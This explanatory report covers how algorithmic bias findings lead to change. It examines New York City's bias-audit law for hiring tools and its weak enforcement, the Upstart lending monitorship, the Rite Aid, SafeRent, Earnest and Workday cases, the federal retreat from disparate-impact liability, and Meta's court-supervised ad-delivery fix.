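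If an employer's tool selects Black applicants at half the rate of white applicants, the employer complies with the law by publishing that figure and can keep using the tool. *Auditing Work* (2024), an interview study of the auditors, calls this the law's most important departure from ordinary discrimination law, which would require the employer to justify the gap. Discrimination law still applies to the employer, but other agencies enforce it.

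The city's lawmakers expected publicity to make applicants avoid employers with biased tools and employers press vendors for better ones. That requires employers to accept that the law covers them, and its definition gives them plenty of room to decide that it doesn't. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's judgment. Two employers could buy the same CV-scoring software, and the one that said the score was just one of several equal factors would not need an audit.

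The definition narrowed during drafting, which *Auditing Work* attributes to industry lobbying. Its researchers read the 46 comments the city received in the last round of consultation. Thirteen came from civil society groups (some of the researchers had contributed to these), seven from developers, six from employment law firms, four from auditing firms and three from job platforms. Labour unions were barely represented. The researchers conclude that most companies came to regard their tools as exempt.

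The law also places every duty on the employer rather than the vendor, because the city has little authority over software companies based elsewhere. The employer that has to publish a bad result therefore usually can't retrain the model.

### How many employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

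These figures don't show that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may not use such a tool, or may use one that falls outside the definition. Others may have been waiting for an auditor, hidden the report where the students didn't look, or completed an audit and decided that publishing it was too risky. Employers can also send notices to applicants by email or post. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, and so can't count the employers that don't comply. The researchers named this situation "null compliance".

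A longer search also found few audits. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Two of the researchers worked for the ACLU, which campaigns against discrimination in hiring. The team found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits of particular tools and jobs. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit. By an industry count, more than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications, though the law would not cover much of it.

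The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection of audits. Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the earlier results. One report disappeared before the researchers could check their data against it. Job applicants can hardly be expected to search more thoroughly, so the pressure lawmakers hoped they would exert has probably been weak.

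*Auditing Work* draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023. Interviewees described great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors, and they disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The interviews may not be typical, because the researchers sent 42 invitations and some auditors with published reports declined. Some auditors also sell advice on model design or on reducing a disparity, but a client who buys only the required report has complied with the law, and any repair is optional.

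### What the published audits can show

Most published impact ratios look good. The 13 distinct reports that *Null Compliance* examined contained 386 ratios, and 96% of them were above 0.8, according to Gerchick and colleagues' summary of that study. In their own larger collection, however, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings fit together better than they seem to, because each audit reports many ratios. If an audit has 20 ratios, and each has an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, the chance of at least one low ratio is

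1 − 0.96²⁰ = 56%

All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, not by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results that included a low ratio, a non-white group was selected at less than four-fifths of the rate of a white group. The rest followed no clear pattern. Very small groups can produce low ratios by chance, so the 53% is not the share of tools that discriminate.

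The ratios that look good are also unreliable, partly because many applicants don't state their race or sex. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for at least some applicants, and in several it was missing for most of them. The law requires auditors to report how many applicants they left out, but not to estimate how including them would have changed the ratios.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how large that difference could be. If a tool selected s of the n known members of a group, and x applicants didn't state their group, the group's true selection rate must lie between these limits:

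s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

The lower limit assumes that all x people belonged to the group and the tool rejected them all. The upper limit assumes that it selected them all. Suppose a tool selects 300 of 500 white applicants and 270 of 500 Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.90, and another 200 applicants don't state their race. If all 200 were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 39% (270/700) to 67% (470/700). The rate for white applicants is 60%, so the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.64 to 1.12.

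Among the ratios for which the researchers could do this calculation, 70% might have been below 0.8 if the missing applicants all belonged to a single group, which the researchers acknowledge is unlikely. When they assumed instead that those applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the share fell to 28%. These figures show how many of the published passes depend on applicants the auditor knew nothing about. They don't estimate how many tools fail the four-fifths rule.

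A second weakness is that the law lets an auditor pool data from every employer that uses a tool, and from different jobs. Pooling can hide disparities in individual positions, as it did at pymetrics. An employer can even rely on an audit that includes none of its own applicants, although employers commonly set different cut-off scores for the same software. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of HireVue tools that seemed to include results from the same underlying analyses, so they were probably not separate checks on four employers.

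When an employer has too little real data, the law allows "test data", which can be almost anything. Sixteen per cent of the reports used test data, 75% used records of real applicants, and the rest were unclear. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores differ between groups only by chance, so auditing them reveals nothing about the tool. In another case, the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

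Auditors even calculated impact ratios differently. Under the law's definition, an impact ratio can never exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained a higher one, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the point of comparison. For example, if three groups have selection rates of 60%, 50% and 45%, the third has a ratio of 0.75 against the first but 0.90 against the second.

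Some companies still advertised their results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit didn't report how many applicants were in each group. One auditor passed tools even when race or sex was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

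The law requires an audit every year, but comparing one year's audit with the next doesn't reliably show whether a tool was fixed. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The reports gave no version number or other sign of whether the vendor had changed the tool in between. Some 2024 reports seemed to use data from the same period as the year before, and others mixed old data with new. A higher ratio could therefore reflect a better model, a different set of applicants or another employer's data. The law doesn't require employers to report what they changed or to test the old and new versions on comparable applicants.

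### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can seek penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. It had done little with this power by June 2025, when its commissioner at the time explained to the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and had not received a significant number of complaints. The commissioner called the department's approach "education-first" (Mayuga (2025), *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

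In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement and judged the enforcement ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem, while the state auditors examined the same companies and identified at least 17 possible violations. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether companies had posted the results properly. Timko and Schmidt have a stake in the subject, since their firm, DCI Consulting Group, produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection.

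The 17 are possible violations, and one company could account for several. But the gap between 17 and one is too wide for differences of opinion to explain. The department had an enforcement workbook and could consult the city's technology office, but it used neither in its review. It also took the 32 names from lists that Cornell University and the ACLU had made of companies with published audits, so the review could not have caught an employer that used a biased tool and published nothing.

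For the rest, the department waited for complaints. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that it received "very few". The state auditors tested the process by calling 311, the city's public information line, with complaints about hiring tools. Three quarters of their calls never reached the department. One operator told the caller to take the complaint to the employer.

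Better call handling would help only a little, because applicants can't complain about software they don't know exists. An employer that ignores the law sends no notice, so the worst violations are the least likely to produce a complaint. *Null Compliance* treats this as a flaw in the law, which its researchers read as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt, however, the state auditors found that the law does allow proactive enforcement and that the department rarely tried it.

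The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources forced it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, track yearly audits, and ask companies for interviews and demonstrations. But it declined to research why people complain so rarely, to set up a process to find violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the possible violations the state auditors had already found.

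The department's leadership and budget changed in 2026. The new commissioner, Samuel Levine, had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In May he told the council that the department could now hire up to 561 people, more than ever before (Levine (2026), in *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*). None of the cases he listed was under Local Law 144. They included $5 million from three delivery apps and a $1.5 million settlement with Dunkin' and Taco Bell franchisees over workers' schedules.

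Employers' lawyers now expect stricter enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, names algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. A council bill introduced in May would create an office of AI oversight inside the department, although intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026) describes the office's work as consumer protection, not hiring. The rule on bias audits hasn't changed with the leadership. The version on the city's website in July 2026 was still the one from 2023. Stricter enforcement would produce more and better audits, but it couldn't compel an employer to fix a tool.

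### Does publication deter biased tools?

Defenders of the law can argue that its main benefit would not show up in published audits. An employer that has to publish its figures may test a tool privately, see a poor result and buy a different one. A vendor may adjust its model before any client asks for an audit. *Null Compliance* notes that employers and developers have strong reasons to aim for a ratio of 0.8, since a lower one attracts scrutiny. The published ratios are mostly high, as they would be if the law worked this way.

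They would also be high if employers with poor results stayed silent. Suppose 400 employers each use a covered tool, and 100 of those tools have an impact ratio below 0.8. If 20 of the 300 employers with better results publish an audit but only one of the other 100 does, 95% of the published audits will show a ratio of at least 0.8, even though the true figure is 75% and no tool has improved.

Employers have good financial reasons not to publish a bias audit. The penalty for a single continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, though the law is somewhat unclear about what counts as one violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published audit could help someone bring one. No federal agency has promised to protect employers that publish an audit under a local law. When Gerchick and colleagues published their study in 2025, they knew of no enforcement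 action under the law.

The published audits don't fit an extreme version of either explanation. More than half contain at least one ratio below 0.8, so some employers did publish unflattering results. But those employers were still using the tools, or at least still posting audits of them, so the prospect of publication hadn't made them switch. Selection seems more important, given how few employers published anything, but measuring it would take different data. The city could get that data by requiring auditors to file with it every audit they complete, including those that clients decide not to post. Comparing the published and unpublished audits would show whether the unpublished results were worse. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a partial version of this, in which employers would have to submit their audits to a central public collection that keeps earlier versions.

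Most newer state laws don't require bias audits. An Illinois law in effect since January 2026 makes it a civil rights violation to use AI in employment decisions in a way that has a discriminatory effect, and it forbids using zip codes as a stand-in for a protected group. Employers must tell workers about the AI but don't have to audit it. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, also relies on notices. Cunningham and Witt point out that the law lets courts consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. That gives employers a reason to look for bias, whereas New York's law mostly discourages them from disclosing what they find.

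### Laws that require a response

Some other laws attach a duty to act, though what triggers the duty varies a good deal.

| Law | What triggers the duty | What the organisation must do | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's insurance rules | Use of outside consumer data, or of models built on it | Test for unfair discrimination and document the steps taken to address it | November 2023, for life insurers |
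| US health-care non-discrimination rule | A patient-care tool that uses race, sex, age or another protected trait as an input | Make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination | May 2025 |
| EU Digital Services Act | An independent audit of a very large platform that ends in anything less than a "positive" opinion | Adopt a written report within a month, setting out the changes or justifying a refusal and naming alternatives | August 2023, for the first platforms |
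| EU AI Act | Likely bias in the data behind a high-risk system, or a system that breaks the Act's rules | Reduce the bias; correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system | August 2026 in the original text |

Colorado's insurance rules go further than New York's law because they cover what the insurer does after a test. But they are weaker in that they don't require an independent audit, as *Auditing Work* notes. Insurers report to the state regulator instead of publishing their results, so the public can't compare a model before and after a correction.

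The health-care rule implements the Affordable Care Act's ban on discrimination. It requires hospitals and other providers that receive federal money to look for tools that use protected traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one they find. This search would turn up a formula that adjusts a patient's score for race, but it would have missed Optum's care-management model, which didn't use race as an input. The rule's general ban on discriminating through such tools could still apply to Optum's model, but a hospital would first have to discover the bias some other way.

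The Digital Services Act comes closest to making organisations respond to their auditors. A platform that rejects a recommendation has to explain why in writing and say what it will do instead. But these audits check compliance with the whole Act, including its rules on illegal content and advertising. Discrimination is one of many risks that platforms have to assess, so a platform could respond to every recommendation without measuring any disparity between groups.

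The EU AI Act classes hiring tools as high-risk and, unlike New York's law, puts its main duties on the vendor. Vendors have to examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to reduce them. If they have reason to think a system already on the market breaks the rules, they have to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. But in November 2025, before these duties applied, the European Commission proposed postponing them for hiring tools and similar systems to as late as December 2027.

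As passed in 2024, Colorado's general AI law required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions about them, and to notify the state's attorney general within 90 days of discovering such discrimination. The legislature later postponed the law's starting date from February to June 2026 to give itself time to revise the law before it took effect.

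## What changes when regulators or courts act on a finding?

New York's audit law lets an employer publish a disparity and go on using the tool. Under US discrimination law, the same disparity can lead to a lawsuit, and the company may have to pay compensation or change its system. But a disparity alone doesn't prove a violation, and companies often settle before a court decides whether their system was unlawful.

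### How a disparity becomes a legal case

A disparate-impact claim doesn't depend on intent. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), a report by a civil rights law firm, sets out the test for lending in three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that a practice, such as the use of a model, has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group.
2. The defendant shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need.
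3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would also serve that need.

Under employment law, a company that uses race, or a close stand-in for race, as an input to its model faces a separate charge of intentional discrimination, even if the model produces no disparity.

In Relman Colfax's experience, credit models often show a significant disparity for at least one group, and a court would probably accept accurate prediction of defaults as a business need. Many lending cases would therefore depend on whether a less discriminatory alternative exists.

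### Why an alternative often exists

Two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people. Suppose 1,000 people from each of groups X and Y apply for loans, and 700 in each group would repay. The lender can choose between two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| X applicants approved | 700 | 640 |
| Y applicants approved | 500 | 560 |
| Total loans | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Loans that default | 80 | 80 |
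| Impact ratio for Y | 0.71 | 0.88 |

If the loans are the same size, the lender earns the same from either model. Each rejects 280 people who would have repaid, but model A rejects 240 from Y and 40 from X, while model B rejects 180 from Y and 100 from X. A lender that uses model A would struggle to explain why it needs that model instead of model B.

Such choices arise because a developer has to decide which variables to include and how to configure the training. Many combinations produce models with nearly the same average error but with errors distributed differently between groups. Ordinary training does not account for this distribution, so the most accurate model is unlikely to be the least discriminatory of those with similar accuracy. The developer can use data on race to compare these models without using race as an input to any of them.

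Relman Colfax finds that alternative models usually score a little worse than the original on the company's accuracy measure, because the original was tuned to score well on it. The firm's earlier report in the same series, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), notes that neither courts nor agencies have said exactly how much worse is acceptable.

Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024) argue in *Modernizing Fair Lending* that judging lenders only by whether groups get equal outcomes has held back useful machine learning and new kinds of data, and that it overlooks differences in how accurately a model identifies creditworthy people in each group. Their argument is a good reason to measure errors as well as approvals, but it doesn't help a lender justify model A, which wrongly rejects six times as many people from Y as from X.

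### The dispute at Upstart

Upstart uses machine learning to approve and price consumer loans, which banks and investors fund. Its model considers where applicants went to college. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that otherwise similar applicants paid more if they had attended colleges that mainly serve Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed the finding, but stopped grouping colleges by their average admission-test scores. In December 2020 Upstart, the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, agreed that Relman Colfax would monitor the model and publish reports.

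The monitor found no evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race. But the impact ratio for Black applicants' approvals was below 0.9, the threshold below which the monitor looks for alternative models. (The public reports omit many exact figures to protect trade secrets.) The monitor retrained the model with many combinations of variables and settings, and scored each version on Upstart's error measure, where lower is better.

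One candidate, Model 2, improved the impact ratios for Black and Hispanic applicants, but its error score was 4.8 points worse than the original's. Another, Model 4, brought the ratio for every tested group to at least 0.9, but its error score was 15.3 points worse. The monitor treated any alternative within 10 points of the original as comparable, so it judged that Model 2 would probably have been viable and did not recommend Model 4. It chose 10 because that was the standard error of the original model's average score, which is how much the average would typically vary from one set of test data to another. It didn't rule out Model 4, because its score was within two standard errors of the original's.

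Upstart compared the models differently. Suppose each model is scored on the same five sets of loans:

| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Set 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's error | 980 | 1,010 | 1,000 | 990 | 1,020 | 1,000 |
| Alternative's error | 985 | 1,014 | 1,005 | 995 | 1,026 | 1,005 |
| Difference | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

The standard error of the original's average is about 7, so the alternative is comparable by the monitor's method. But it did worse on every set, and the standard error of the difference is only about 0.3, so the alternative is clearly less accurate by Upstart's method.

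Upstart's method is better for determining which model is more accurate. But the legal test is whether the alternative would reasonably serve the lender's needs, which depends on how much the lost accuracy matters in practice. The agreement, published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), called for alternatives that maintain the model's "predictiveness", a term each side could interpret differently.

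The evidence is mixed on whether the alternative model's worse performance matters in practice. In one experiment, the monitor trained simplified models on loans made before December 2018. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on other loans from that period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, and it beat the original on two of five subsets of the later loans. But the monitor had used data up to 2021 to decide which variables to drop, which may have helped the alternative. Upstart typically updates its model only for a gain of at least one point, which suggests it would regard a loss of 4.8 points as more than noise. The monitor expected less discriminatory models to bring Upstart more in fees, but the banks and investors might earn less and move their money elsewhere.

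Upstart replaced its model before the monitor had finished, so it could not adopt Model 2 as it stood. It adopted nearly all the other recommendations, and now tests for disparities before every update and searches for alternatives whenever a group's ratio falls below 0.9. But it rejected the monitor's standard for comparing accuracy. It also developed its own method of reducing disparities, which it plans to use mainly when a ratio is below 0.8. Upstart's website carries a joint statement acknowledging that the monitor did not validate Upstart's claims for this method.

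The monitoring lasted more than three years and improved Upstart's testing, but the final report gives no figure showing that the gap in approvals narrowed. The report warns that even elaborate testing could become "window-dressing" if any loss of accuracy is enough to rule out an alternative.

### Rite Aid, SafeRent and Earnest

Three other cases ended with binding terms:

| | Rite Aid | SafeRent | Earnest |
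|---|---|---|---|
| System | Face recognition in shops | Scores for prospective tenants | Decisions on student loans |
| Who brought the case | Federal Trade Commission | Rejected renters | Massachusetts Attorney General |
| Date of settlement | December 2023 | November 2024 (final approval) | July 2025 |
| Money | No fine | $2.275 million | $2.5 million |
| Main change | Five-year ban; deletion of images and algorithms | No scores for people with housing vouchers, for five years | New controls on unfair lending |
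| Check on the change | Yearly certification by the chief executive | Outside validation of any new score | Regular reports to the state |

The drugstore chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Rite Aid Banned from Using AI Facial Recognition* (2023), the system falsely flagged customers, particularly women and people of colour. The FTC accused the company of failing to take reasonable precautions, rather than applying the three-step test. Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology* lists the alleged failures, which include never testing the system's accuracy or assessing whether it would harm some groups more than others. A regulator that takes this approach can build a case on a company's failure to check for such problems, without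 having to find a better model.

The FTC also made Rite Aid delete its images and any algorithms developed from them, and tell third parties to do the same. When Microsoft withdrew its celebrity photographs, the models that others had trained on them stayed in circulation. But Rite Aid said it had stopped using the technology more than three years before the order, so the ban mainly kept it from starting again. The company had also gone bankrupt two months before the order (Fortune, 2023). The outside assessments in the order cover information security, according to WRNJ Radio's *Rite Aid banned from using AI facial recognition*, and don't test for bias.

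SafeRent sells landlords reports on prospective tenants. Its score ignored housing vouchers, which public authorities use to pay more than 73% of the rent on average, according to Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represented renters who sued in May 2022. The score therefore left out the safest part of the rent. The renters argued that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic voucher holders in particular.

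SafeRent replied that landlords made the final decision. The judge let the disputed claims proceed, and the Justice Department filed a statement supporting the renters' position, according to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*. The parties then settled, so the court never decided whether the score was discriminatory. The *SafeRent Final Approval Order* (2024) certifies the groups of renters "for purposes of settlement only".

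Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024) reports that landlords must now certify that an applicant has no voucher before they can get a score. If SafeRent develops a new score, a third party acceptable to the plaintiffs must validate it, according to Fortune (2024). This gives the plaintiffs some control over the next version, which is rare. But landlords still receive the rest of the screening report, and nobody seems to have published data on whether more voucher holders now get apartments.

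A state regulator brought the case against Earnest. ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) describes a three-stage lending process, in use since 2014, that applied automatic "knockout rules". The state alleged that Earnest had failed to reduce the risk of harm to Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. One disputed input was the default rate among former students of an applicant's college, which can penalise people for where they studied.

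Earnest agreed to a formal assurance instead of a court order. The company must set up a detailed governance structure for its models (DLA Piper, *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models*, 2025) and report regularly on its compliance (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Massachusetts AG Reaches Settlement with Student Loan Company Earnest Operations LLC*, 2025). A regulator that reads those reports may notice if Earnest returns to its earlier practices, but the accounts of the settlement don't include approval rates from before or after it.

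### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its AI hiring tools and was rejected every time. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) adds that some rejections allegedly arrived within hours. The case therefore began with applicants' experience rather than an audit.

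Workday says its customers make the hiring decisions. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court accepted that Workday could still be liable as the employers' agent, since the employers had plausibly handed over the work of rejecting and advancing candidates. If that reasoning holds, a discrimination suit, unlike New York's audit law, can reach the company that can retrain the model.

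The judge rejected the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a collective claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. Workday argued that federal age law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, and two appeals courts elsewhere have agreed, according to HR Dive. The judge disagreed and in July 2026 refused Workday an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A higher court could still rule for Workday.

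In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that the plaintiffs could not see Workday's internal bias tests, because the company's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday has said publicly that it tests its products rigorously, but the court held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit did not waive confidentiality. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood advise companies to put their lawyers in charge of such tests.

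That advice protects companies, but it could make internal audits less useful. The court relied partly on Workday's statement that the tests were for legal advice and not for business use. If a company gives test results to its engineers so they can fix the product, it may find it harder to keep the results confidential.

The court also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no right to demand the data from them. Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it. The plaintiffs' lawyers also caused delays. In an order published on Justia, the court criticised them for still not having subpoenaed any outside companies months after receiving Workday's customer list in October 2025.

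On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age claim and to reject a wider class action over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained for the case doesn't include it. Workday also says that applicants described the same rejections and silence whether they applied to one of the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature or to one of nearly 500 that hadn't.

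The last point weakens the applicants' accounts as evidence, but it doesn't show that the features are fair. Most job applications fail with or without AI, so a biased feature could change who gets rejected without changing what a rejection looks like. Comparing each group's selection rates with the feature on and off would be much more informative. The hearing is set for March 9, 2027, more than four years after Mobley sued. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

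### The federal retreat

The Justice Department supported the tenants in the SafeRent case but has since turned against disparate impact, the legal theory they used. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (Federal Register, 2025). The order directed agencies to give such cases low priority. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil rights groups, writes in its critique *Trump's Executive Order* that the order also pushed agencies to drop pending cases and ask courts to lift earlier orders.

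Lending and housing regulators followed with similar changes. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, removed disparate impact from its guidance and temporarily halted fair-lending examinations. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a matching change to its lending rules, according to Cooley's *DOJ Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Narrowing Civil Rights Enforcement*. In January 2026, the housing department proposed dropping all its disparate-impact regulations, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*.

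The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers federally funded programmes. The change took effect in December 2025 without public consultation, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) followed in June, and the health department has made a similar change. Individuals have been unable to sue under these rules since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, so nobody else can enforce them once an agency drops them.

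The Justice Department says its rule restores the original meaning of Title VI, avoids constitutional problems and reduces compliance costs. The executive order's main argument is that fear of liability pushes businesses to consider race and balance their results by it. That argument has some force when developers search for alternative models, because they choose a model partly for its effect on racial groups, even though the model doesn't use race to assess applicants. But if the law drops the disparate-impact test altogether, a lender has no duty to choose a model with less disparate impact, even when that model costs it nothing.

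Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What’s Next?* points out that the federal government may still infer intentional discrimination from statistics showing unequal results. That inference will seldom help with a model whose developers never meant to disadvantage anyone. The federal retreat from disparate-impact liability also leaves private claims under employment law in place, which is why Mobley's case continues.

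### How states have responded

Massachusetts brought its case against Earnest under state law, less than three months after the executive order. Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* describes the case as part of a pattern of states acting as federal enforcement shrinks.

California's Civil Rights Council issued employment regulations that took effect on October 1, 2025. They confirm that the state's ban on job discrimination covers automated decision systems, and they treat a company that screens applicants for an employer as that employer's agent. Employers must keep the systems' data for four years, which should make it easier to test a complaint. The regulations don't require a bias audit, but a court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and recent the tests were, and what the employer did about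 the results.

This last provision rewards an employer for acting on what it finds. It also discourages secrecy, because an employer that wants credit for its tests in court will probably have to reveal them. The rules may also matter outside California. In June 2026, the judge in Mobley's case let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360.

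Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that, since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from defending against discrimination claims by blaming AI software.

### What enforcement adds, and how long it takes

Publicity helped improve face-analysis software partly because customers wanted a more accurate product. SafeRent's customers are landlords, who have little reason to demand a score that treats rejected applicants better. The lawsuit gave those applicants money and a say over any future score, which bad publicity probably would not have done. Legal pressure can also lead a company to open its model to inspection, as Upstart did when it let the monitor examine its model after the two advocacy groups wrote to it about possible discrimination.

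But enforcement is slower than publicity. The companies audited in Gender Shades released new versions within about half a year of the auditors' warning. The SafeRent case took two and a half years from lawsuit to final approval, and the Mobley case will take longer. The face-analysis companies had an easier problem, though, because fixing it made the product better for everyone. The comparison therefore somewhat exaggerates the advantage of publicity.

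Developers can replace a model before a case about it ends, as happened at Upstart. An order about one version may be obsolete by then, but a duty to test every new version would still cover the replacement. Enforcement may also lead other companies to fix their models before anyone sues. Relman Colfax knows of companies that used its reports to improve their own testing, but nobody has measured how much this reduced disparities.

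Rite Aid, SafeRent, Earnest and Upstart accepted new obligations, but none of the accounts of these cases includes a re-audit showing a smaller disparity. The Justice Department's settlement with Meta is unusual because it set numerical targets for the disparity itself.

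## Did the court-supervised change to Meta's ad delivery work?

In January 2023 Meta switched on a system that changes who sees housing ads on Facebook, Instagram and Messenger. The disparity that the settlement targeted shrank, but fewer people saw the ads. A court could enforce the change, an outside reviewer checked the results every four months, and academics later ran their own test. Few other fixes for bias have this much evidence behind them.

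### From ad targeting to ad delivery

In 2016 ProPublica reported that Facebook (now Meta) let advertisers exclude users by race. The fault was in ad targeting, where advertisers choose who may see an ad, and the company could fix it by removing the option.

An ad's budget rarely covers everyone the advertiser has targeted, so the platform's software picks which of them will see it. This step is called ad delivery. In 2019 Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues tested that software from outside by running pairs of ads in a way that separated the platform's choices from the advertiser's. According to Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, these experiments showed that delivery was skewed by gender and race. An advertiser could therefore target everyone alike and still reach mostly white users.

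In March 2019 Meta settled a lawsuit by the National Fair Housing Alliance and other plaintiffs. By that December it had removed housing-ad targeting options that described protected groups or were closely related to them, and had opened a public library of housing ads. It also modified Lookalike Audiences, a tool that finds users who resemble an advertiser's existing customers, and renamed it Special Ad Audiences. Sapiezynski and colleagues later tested both versions and found that demographic bias persisted. Such a tool can produce racial bias without using data on race, because people who resemble a mostly white group of customers in other ways will often be white too.

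In a separate federal case, the housing department filed a complaint in August 2018 and charged the company with discrimination the day before the private settlement. Three years of negotiation followed. On June 21, 2022, the Justice Department sued Meta and filed a settlement the same day. The department alleged that Meta's delivery algorithms relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*.

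Meta changed its ad delivery system without accepting the finding of bias. It agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and to build what it called the Variance Reduction System. It also paid a penalty of $115,054, the highest the law allowed. Meta denied any wrongdoing (Reuters, 2022), and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) records only that the government "alleges" the delivery system introduced disparities.

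The threat of a trial probably helped. Without an agreement on numerical targets, the settlement would have lapsed, and the government planned to take the case to court if that happened. The two sides agreed in January 2023, more than six years after ProPublica's report. Meta also chose to apply the system to job and credit ads, which the settlement didn't cover.

### How the Variance Reduction System works

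The system compares the people who see an ad with the ad's eligible audience, which is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days.

Both comparisons count impressions, meaning single showings of an ad. A group's eligible share is its share of all the ad impressions that the eligible audience received in those 30 days. Once the new ad is running, the system measures the delivered share, which is the group's share of that ad's impressions. The variance is half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs:

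variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

Suppose men and women each have an eligible share of 50%, but 40% of the ad's impressions go to men and 60% to women:

variance = ½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1

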